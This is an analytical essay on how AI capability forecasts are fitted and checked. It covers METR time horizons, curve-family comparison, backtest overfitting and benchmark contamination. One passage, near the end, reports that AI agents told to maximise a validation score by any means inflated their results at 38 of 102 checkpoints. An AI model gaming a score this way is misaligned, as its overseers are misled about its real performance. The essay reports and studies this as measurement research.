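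Even on checkable tasks, equal steps on METR's chart may not mean equal progress. METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced that assumption with a flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 systems, which predicted held-out results better. (METR's March 2026 study of such modelling choices appears in its *Notes*.) Their curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

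Between GPT-4 in early 2023 and o1 in late 2024, horizons crossed most of that flat stretch. The chart therefore probably overstates progress in those two years relative to the years since. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if the relationship between task length and difficulty can be flat over one range, it could also flatten or steepen somewhere between a week and a year, where METR has little or no data.

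### Horizons on real research work

A trend that is correct on METR's tasks could still mislead about ordinary work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 for their internal tasks. At 80% success, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. METR horizons estimated from a general capability score were 41 and 33 times as high. The original AI 2027 scenario's forecast was more than 100 times too high.

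METR had expected some gap, because its human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. A constant gap delays an exponential trend without changing its growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or just under two years at 4.3 months each. Slower growth would matter more, and Naam writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

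OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates that rose from March to October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. As a rough check, an S-shaped curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

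The difference arises because the October curve is shallower. Success improved most on the longer tasks, so the short tasks that determine the 80% horizon changed less. A mixture of easy and hard kinds of work also makes a curve shallow, and OpenAI reports success rates from 79% for monitoring training runs down to 25% for writing some kinds of code. The 80% figures in this calculation are extrapolations, since both lie well below two hours, but they show that Naam's slow growth and OpenAI's large gains are compatible. Neither is measured on a fixed set of tasks, so if researchers hand over harder work as systems improve, both will understate progress.

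### A steeper line or a single jump

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, reported on a possible change of slope at the company. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

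A few high scores can come from a lasting change in slope or from a single jump. Suppose an index rises by one point a month. A system released five months after a change would score ten points above the starting level whether the change was a one-off jump of five points or a doubling of the rate. After twelve months, the jump would give 17 points above the starting level and the doubled rate 24. Researchers can tell the two apart only with scores from systems released well after the change.

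Anthropic's public systems didn't settle whether the rate of progress had risen or capability had jumped once. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that they fitted a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The evidence against a single jump comes from internal systems, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. Adding recent internal systems raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump hard to defend. The case for a lasting increase in the rate of progress therefore depends on a few data points, most of which outsiders can't examine.

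The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also depends on dating the change to October 2025. If the analysts chose that date because the scores seemed to bend there, the real uncertainty is larger. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more doubts from METR. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

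How long the steeper trend will last depends on its cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with wide uncertainty. If that is right, the speed-up could lead to further speed-ups. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

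## How misspecification and overfitting are diagnosed

A forecaster can often find signs of a badly chosen curve in the data already collected. Each of the usual checks can miss a problem that another would catch, and none can detect a change of shape that begins beyond the range of the data.

### Residuals and moving parameters

The simplest check, which needs only the data and the fitted curve, is to plot the residuals in order of size or date. If the family has the right shape, the residuals scatter randomly around zero, so long runs with the same sign suggest that the shape is wrong. For example, a straight line fitted to noise-free points from 0.05*x*² at *x* = 1 to 10 leaves two positive residuals, then six negative ones, then two positive. The largest residual is only 0.6, though, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hide the pattern.

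Nguyen and Fithian found a pattern like this in METR's time-horizon data. They grouped tasks by length and compared observed success rates with the fitted curves. For six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, success rates hardly changed from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, while the fitted curves fell steadily. Some horizons from their better-fitting curves lay outside METR's 95% intervals, which assume METR's curve has the right shape.

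They also checked whether results varied as much as the fitted curve implied. METR runs each system several times on each task. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates given by the curve, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty, so extra runs on an old task add much less information than new tasks do.

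Another check is to refit the curve after dropping some points, or after adding them one at a time in order of date, and see how far the parameters and the forecast move. If they move a lot, a few points determine the result. When METR dropped the 34 publicly available tasks from its suite of 228, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of long machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR saw no sign that the model had memorised them, so the fall may only reflect how much a few tasks can influence the estimate.

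Parameters can also stay steady when the curve is wrong. For the five invented systems in the first section, a line fitted to the first three scores rises by 11.5 points per system, a line fitted to four by 11.3, and a line fitted to all five by 11.6. The three lines forecast scores of 96%, 95% and 97% for a system with ten times the compute of the largest, but the true score is 88%.

### Scores for comparing families

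Two standard scores compare families by how well they fit, with a penalty for each parameter. They are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L̂*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L̂*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L̂* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting member of the family. Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC when *n* is at least 8.

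A leave-one-out score replaces the penalty with a direct test. The forecaster leaves out each point in turn, fits the curve to the others, and adds up the log-probabilities that the fits assign to the missing points:

LOO = Σ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | all the other data).

The table applies these ideas to the five systems. It assumes noise of one point per score and omits a constant shared by every family. The S-curve's ceiling is fixed at 100%. For leave-one-out, the table gives the typical miss in percentage points, which is easier to read than a log-probability.

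| Family | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Leave-one-out miss | Forecast at 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 97% |
| S-curve | 2 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 88% |
| Quartic | 5 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Too few points to fit | 217% |

AIC slightly favours the S-curve, and BIC slightly favours the quartic, whose forecast is absurd. The differences are too small to justify any choice. None of the scores measures error outside the range of the data, where the three families disagree.

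Simulation can show beforehand how reliable such a comparison would be. The forecaster takes the best-fitting member of each rival family, generates many artificial data sets from it with realistic noise, and counts how often the comparison picks the family that produced them. For the line and the S-curve, with five systems and one point of noise, the family that fits better is the correct one only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

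To reach 95%, the forecaster would need about fourteen times as many systems in the same range. Adding one system at ten times the compute would instead raise the figure to about 99%. These answers depend on the assumed noise and on one of the rival families being close to the truth. A simulation can show that the comparison reliably picks the right family in simulated data even if none of the families is right for the real systems.

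### METR's test of its own success curve

In March 2026, METR published a note that put its time-horizon method through several of these checks. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve,

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h*(1/4)^(1/β).

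The note explains a mistake that METR had corrected earlier that month. The fitting program included regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong system completes most of the tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve extends further before it falls to 50%. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

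METR then exposed a problem with the curve itself by counting every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real systems occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. A few such failures therefore make the best-fitting curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon.

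A logistic curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic time scale, so its slope on short tasks also determines its predictions for long ones. Before the change, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, and the curve put its 20% horizon at about 120 hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can't test this prediction. The same change had no large effect on any other system's 50% horizon, probably because the others failed enough of the long tasks to constrain the curve.

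METR also fitted eleven alternative curves. Some capped success at 99.5% or gave every system the same slope. Others used S-shapes that allow more failures on easy tasks, or followed the observed success rates without a formula. For Opus 4.6, the estimated horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems and raised their 80% horizons. The estimates generally stayed within METR's published intervals, but this is a weak test because the intervals are so wide.

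Very different formulas can also give similar results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the logistic curve with exponential decay on maths problems. Both formulas ranked the systems in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The fit therefore gives little evidence about why systems fail on longer problems.

### Holding out whole families of tasks

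METR used leave-one-group-out validation to choose among the curves. Its tasks come in about 80 families, and tasks within a family can be so similar that the result on one predicts the result on another. For each system, METR left out one family at a time, fitted each curve to the other families, and scored its predictions for the tasks left out.

The curve with the lowest error on both measures used one slope for all systems. METR had also tried pulling each system's slope towards the average, and the harder it pulled, the better the predictions became. The separate slopes had been overfitting to chance variation in each system's results. The earlier mistake had instead pulled the slopes towards zero, which has no such justification.

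Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with different groupings of the families, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. Predictions improved further when they added a flexible curve for difficulty, also shared by all systems. METR had tried a separate flexible curve for each system without success. Sharing the curve let Nguyen and Fithian correct a misspecification without much overfitting, because they fitted it to results from 26 systems. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance.

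The way tasks are grouped may explain why Gulyas (2026) and METR reported different results for isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas found that its average squared error in five-fold cross-validation was 0.112, against 0.121 for the logistic curve. METR also tried isotonic regression but did not list it among the curves that predicted left-out task families well. Gulyas does not mention keeping families together, and a random split would favour a curve flexible enough to fit patterns specific to each family.

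Leaving out task families cannot test a curve's predictions for tasks longer than any in the suite. The winning curve also uses the same slope for every system, which fixes the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons, so a chart of one adds no information to a chart of the other. This fixed ratio may not hold for real work, since OpenAI's internal success rates imply that its 50% horizon grew much faster than its 80% horizon during 2026.

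### Errors in the human times

All these checks treat each task's length as known. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of the true time. For tasks nobody completed, it uses estimated times, and it estimates that 80% of these are within a factor of four. Many of the tasks listed as longest probably have times that are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems.

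METR estimated the size of this effect by adding artificial noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extending that trend back to zero noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It also brought the estimates from different curves closer together, with four of them now between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. But the correction is a very uncertain extrapolation. In repeated simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contained raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

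The trend is much less sensitive to assumptions about human performance than the individual horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertain human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

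This is expected if the errors are similar at every task length. If all human times are double what they should be, all horizons are too, and the slope on a logarithmic chart stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler raises but could not test without more of METR's data.

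### The dispute over 80% horizons

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Such a horizon can be defined for a "typical" task, which is of average difficulty for its length, or for a task picked at random from all those of that length. The post calls the second definition "marginal".

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for a given length. Half the tasks of that length are easier, and it succeeds on 99% of those. The other half are harder, and it succeeds on 17%. Its success rate on a random task of that length is then only 58%, because its rate on easier tasks can't be far above 80%, but its rate on harder ones can be far below. At 50% success the two effects cancel, so the horizon is the same whether it is defined by the average task or by a random one.

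The post originally said that METR measured the typical horizon. A METR staff member replied that its method is closer to measuring the marginal horizon, because METR fits the curve to easy and hard tasks of each length together, which makes the curve shallower. The post's author conceded the error but still doubted that METR's figure matched either definition.

A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition is correct. But his own model, which also used it, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading systems. He suggested that the post had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. His calculation used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

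Isotonic regression is a rough check because it averages the observed results of easy and hard tasks together without assuming how difficulty varies.

| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | About 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Reanalysis, typical task | 21 minutes | About 110 minutes |
| Reanalysis, random task | 0.8 minutes | About 5 minutes |
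| Gulyas, isotonic regression | 22 minutes | About 90 minutes |

The isotonic figures are far above the reanalysis's figures for a random task, which suggests that the reanalysis overestimated the effect of hard tasks. The error may come from its formula's assumption that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. The isotonic estimates depend on the same uncertain human times, so they don't determine the exact value.

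Forecasts depend on the definition used. Under exponential growth in the reanalysis, the 80% horizon is forecast to reach one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030 for random ones.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study used expanding-window validation, which is closer to real forecasting than leaving out scattered tasks. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, measured its errors on later data, added one more observation to the fit, and repeated. The study covered four measures of capability:

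- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon;
- an index built from several maths tests;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that allows five attempts at writing working code, with no outside tools.

The eight candidate models were a straight line, a pair of lines (one for systems trained to reason at length and one for the rest), a line with at most one break, and five accelerating curves, including a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters, was used to choose whether to include a break in the line.

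Epoch AI measured errors at five distances, from the next data point to a year ahead, and decided beforehand that six months would be the main one. A researcher free to pick the distance afterwards could have chosen whichever favoured a particular curve. The study also prepared the data in four ways and calculated some of the errors in two. There were 24 combinations of measure, preparation and error calculation, and counting all five distances equally would have given 120 rankings of the eight curves.

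The pair of lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning systems started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning systems appeared, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

To test whether the rankings depended on particular data points, Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time, or one block of 10% of the data for the versions with daily values. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. With twenty observations, a curve needed to beat the winner in only one trial. Several accelerating curves also performed well on individual measures, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but did not give a precise growth rate.

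This check helps find results that depend on one system, but the 5% is not a probability of error, because the trials share almost all their data, and so do the windows. Only two to four non-overlapping six-month periods fit between the first cut-off and April 2026, depending on the measure, so chance in the same few periods could have affected the results for all the curves.

The comparison also left out curves that level off, such as S-curves. Epoch AI restricted the five accelerating curves so that they could not bend downwards, and only the two families made of separate straight pieces could have shown a slowdown. The study is therefore good evidence for acceleration over a single straight line, but not over an S-curve.

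### Whether the reasoning split was held out

The winning curve's parameters passed a held-out test, but the choice to split the trend into two lines was not tested this way. Epoch AI chose the split in 2026, after seeing that progress had changed at about the time reasoning systems appeared. OpenAI released the first of these systems, o1-preview, in September 2024. On two of the measures, the earliest windows end before that date, when a forecaster would have had no reason to draw a second line and no data to fit it to.

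The split also uses information that a forecaster would not have had. Predicting a later system's score requires knowing whether that system is a reasoning system. By late 2025 this was easy to guess for a leading system, but in mid-2024 it was not.

The split could still be a good explanation. It has a plausible cause and did well on three measures, although all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. But its advantage over the other curves comes partly from hindsight, so a fair test would use only systems released after Epoch AI published the split.

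Some later evidence counts against extending the straight-line trend for reasoning systems unchanged. METR estimates, in a passage Zvi quotes, that recent progress at Anthropic has been twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The leading systems both before and after October 2025 were reasoning systems, so a single straight line for them would not have predicted the speedup. The evidence that the slope has changed for good is limited, however, because it depends on Anthropic's unreleased systems.

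### The cost of trying many curves

Even without hindsight, the best of many curves tends to look better than it is. If eight equally good curves had independent errors, the winner's score would overstate its performance by about 1.4 standard errors on average, or 2.5 with a hundred curves. Real candidates make errors similar to each other's, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

Investors have the same problem when they choose a trading strategy by its backtest, a simulation of how it would have performed on past prices. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed a way to measure it. Their probability of backtest overfitting is the chance that the strategy with the best results in one sample does worse than the median strategy in another.

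To estimate it, the researcher collects the daily profits and losses of all *N* strategies tried and divides the period into an even number of blocks, such as 16. There are 12,870 ways to pick eight of them. For each, the researcher finds the best strategy in the chosen eight and its rank *r* among all the strategies in the other eight, where *r* = *N* is best. The relative rank is then converted to log-odds:

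λ = ln[ω/(1 − ω)], with ω = *r*/(*N* + 1).

The estimated probability is the share of splits in which λ is negative, meaning that the winner fell below the median.

Bailey and colleagues tested this method on 8,800 versions of a rule for trading on certain days of the month. On random prices, the best version had a high Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 1.27, but the estimated probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version's Sharpe ratio was 1.54 and the estimated probability was only 13%. The method distinguished the real pattern from chance even though the backtests looked similar.

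The probability of overfitting depends on both the number of attempts and the amount of data. In simulations with one moderately good strategy among 99 worthless ones, it was 70–80%. With twice as many strategies it was 75–85%, and with twice as much data it was 40–50%. Hiding failed attempts makes the estimated probability too low. Using the method to choose a strategy defeats its purpose, because the choice then overfits the new score too.

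### What does not carry over from finance

Bailey and colleagues had 1,000 daily results for each strategy in these tests. A trend in AI capabilities may be fitted to a few dozen systems, so 16 blocks would contain only one or two systems each. Eight candidate curves also allow only eight possible ranks, so the estimate is coarse.

A larger problem is that the method mixes early and late blocks on both sides of the split. This works for a trading rule, which makes a profit or loss every day. But a trend curve has to be fitted first, and if both halves contain systems from the whole period, the test only measures interpolation. An expanding window avoids this but provides far fewer tests.

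The method also measures only the overfitting that comes from selection. If one family performs best in every block but has the wrong shape beyond the data, the estimated probability of overfitting will still be close to zero. Bailey and colleagues similarly warn that a trading strategy may suit one set of market conditions and fail when those conditions change after the data end.

Saks (2026), in *The Validation Crisis*, tries to adapt these tools to forecasts of advanced AI. Saks argues that published intervals are too narrow because they don't account for how many versions of a forecast the forecaster tried. But the financial correction assumes independent returns from a process that doesn't change over time, and AI progress fits neither assumption. The correction also requires the number of versions tried, which forecasters rarely publish.

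Saks predicted that the correction would widen the interval of one well-known forecast by a factor of at least 2.3, but the calculated factor was 1.285. Saks attributes the miss to an overconfident guess, not to the method. Neither number shows how wide the interval should have been. Determining that would require checking how often the intervals contained the actual outcomes in a set of past forecasts.

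Saks also proposes reconstructing each forecast using only what was known when it appeared, then scoring it against what has happened since. This proposal carries over more easily. It doesn't require counting discarded versions, because a published forecast can't change to fit later results.

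## How test sets stop being held out

A test score can check a forecast only if nothing about the test influenced how developers built or chose the system. Developers can break this condition by scoring many versions on the same test, training on text that contains the questions, or choosing which scores to publish and which skills to train.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and a developer has 100 systems that only guess. Every system's true accuracy is 50%, and each measured score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the highest score will be about 54%.

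Extra attempts of this kind raise the best score slowly, but a developer who uses earlier scores to design the next submission can raise it much faster. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among the kept sets. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The table gives approximate expected scores on the 1,000-question test. On new questions, every submission would still score about 50%.

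| Random submissions | Best single score | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

An honest analyst can overfit to a held-out set by using it to choose a model's inputs. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their training and held-out sets each contained 10,000 examples, and every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new examples.

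### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which lets an analyst consult the held-out data many times but reveals very little each time. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the algorithm measures its accuracy on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the algorithm returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
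3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. The noise hides the influence of any single held-out example, so the analyst can't adapt to chance patterns in the sample. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

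The mathematical guarantee is much weaker in practice than this result suggests. Under the formula, about 5.5 million held-out examples are needed to keep 100 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. If the analyst had fixed all 100 classifiers in advance, about 1,700 would be enough. The experiment used less cautious settings than the proof requires.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants need to know only their best score so far. It reports a new score, rounded to the nearest step, only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set step. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the entrant's lowest error so far is 30%. If the next submission has an error of 29.6%, the Ladder still reports 30%. If it has an error of 28.7%, the Ladder reports 29%. An error rate can fall by a full step only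 a limited number of times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden answers.

With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Under the majority-vote attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error is proportional to √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with *k*. Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets the step automatically, using 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition. It produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so the protection had little effect on how honest entrants ranked.

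### Why reuse has often done little harm

Most leaderboards have no such protection, yet overfitting from reuse seems to be rare. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 competitions on Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, and the organisers rank them on another part at the end. Scores on the two parts agreed closely. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

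The exceptions mostly had unusual test data. One competition had only 90 public test examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues also found large gaps between the two scores more often than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. Reuse may therefore have had some effect, but on a very large test set, a gap too big to be due to chance can still be tiny.

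Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason for the small effect may be that entrants look at their score only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best, which is in effect using the Ladder. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a similar idea with AI agents that design and train machine-learning systems. On eight data sets, agents that were told only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw the full score.

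Such sparse feedback also gives a useful bound on the error in measured accuracy. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence overall.

Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. These inflated gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce the work from a short description, without the validation data. Genuine gains mostly survived, because a few words about the design were enough to recreate them.

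The Kaggle result may not apply to systems trained on text from across the web. Kaggle keeps the answers secret, so entrants can learn about them only through their scores, whereas a language model may have been trained on the questions and answers. Kaggle also splits its test data at random into two parts. If both parts had leaked onto the web, scores on both would be too high by about the same amount, so comparing them would not show that they were inflated.

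### What rebuilt test sets found

Researchers can look for that kind of error by building a new test the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition tests that developers had used heavily for almost ten years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test.

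They divided the change in error into three parts:

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S*′) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D*′)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*S*′)].

Here *L* is the error rate, *S* is the old test, *D* is the source of its images, and *S*′ and *D*′ are the new test and its source. The first bracket measures adaptation to the old test, the second measures any difference in difficulty between the sources, and the third measures sampling noise in the new test. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling noise could explain only about one percentage point.

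Recht and colleagues compared older and newer systems to see whether accuracy fell on the new test set because developers had adapted to the old one or because the new one was harder. Developers had tuned the newer systems after many more rounds of testing, so those systems should have lost the most accuracy if adaptation were the cause. But the ranking hardly changed, and the best systems tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, the strongest system fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

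Part of that difference arises because a system near 100% makes few errors. Converting each accuracy to a position on a bell curve adjusts for this, and on that scale both systems fell by about 0.45 standard deviations. That still gives no sign that the stronger system had overfitted more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they got almost the original ImageNet scores when they used only the easiest of their candidate images. A lower score on a rebuilt test therefore does not by itself show overfitting.

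For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the public GSM8K test. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems or 4.4 of the new ones, so the new set was not noticeably harder. Yet some language models scored up to 8% lower on it, while the leading models scored about the same on both. A general difference in difficulty would not explain such uneven drops, which can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

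Systems that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems in GSM1k, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K. The relationship was only moderate, though, and even the overfitted systems could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, a small system, lost 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

Small drops are also hard to detect. For a system that scores about 80%, chance alone could produce a 3-point gap between two tests of this size. Zhang and colleagues therefore relied mainly on patterns across whole families of systems, such as Phi and Mistral. Mistral's largest system was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting. The researchers doubted that the company had kept the test out of only that system's training data. They thought it more likely that a strong enough system can solve new problems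 whether or not it has seen the old ones.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

By 2026, contamination had become a problem for the leading systems too. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A system gets a bug report and the code as it was before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests it can't see. But the original repairs are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), advised other developers to do the same.

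OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of each problem. Each system reproduced exact fixes or details of the problem text for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. This shows that the systems had seen some of the problems in training, but not how much that exposure had raised their scores.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the bug report did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software release had introduced the parameter. The 31 problems are 6.2% of the test, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If memory helped with even some of these problems, it could account for a large part of a gain of that size.

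The test had another fault that lowered scores. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI system had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set), often tests that rejected correct repairs. A system that solved every other problem but none of these would score about 84%. A forecaster who saw scores level off near that figure could easily mistake a fault in the test for a limit on AI. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

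OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, after finding much less contamination there. Leading systems' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Since 80.3% is more than the roughly 70% of tasks that were sound, systems must have passed some broken ones. This can happen when a test checks too little, or when a system guesses or remembers a requirement that the task leaves out.

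### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Developers can choose which results to publish even when the test questions are new. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed systems and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, and a system with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To show how this could raise a published score, the researchers, several of whom work for the rival developer Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them.

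LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. LMArena had also stressed that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases. The blogger Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score.

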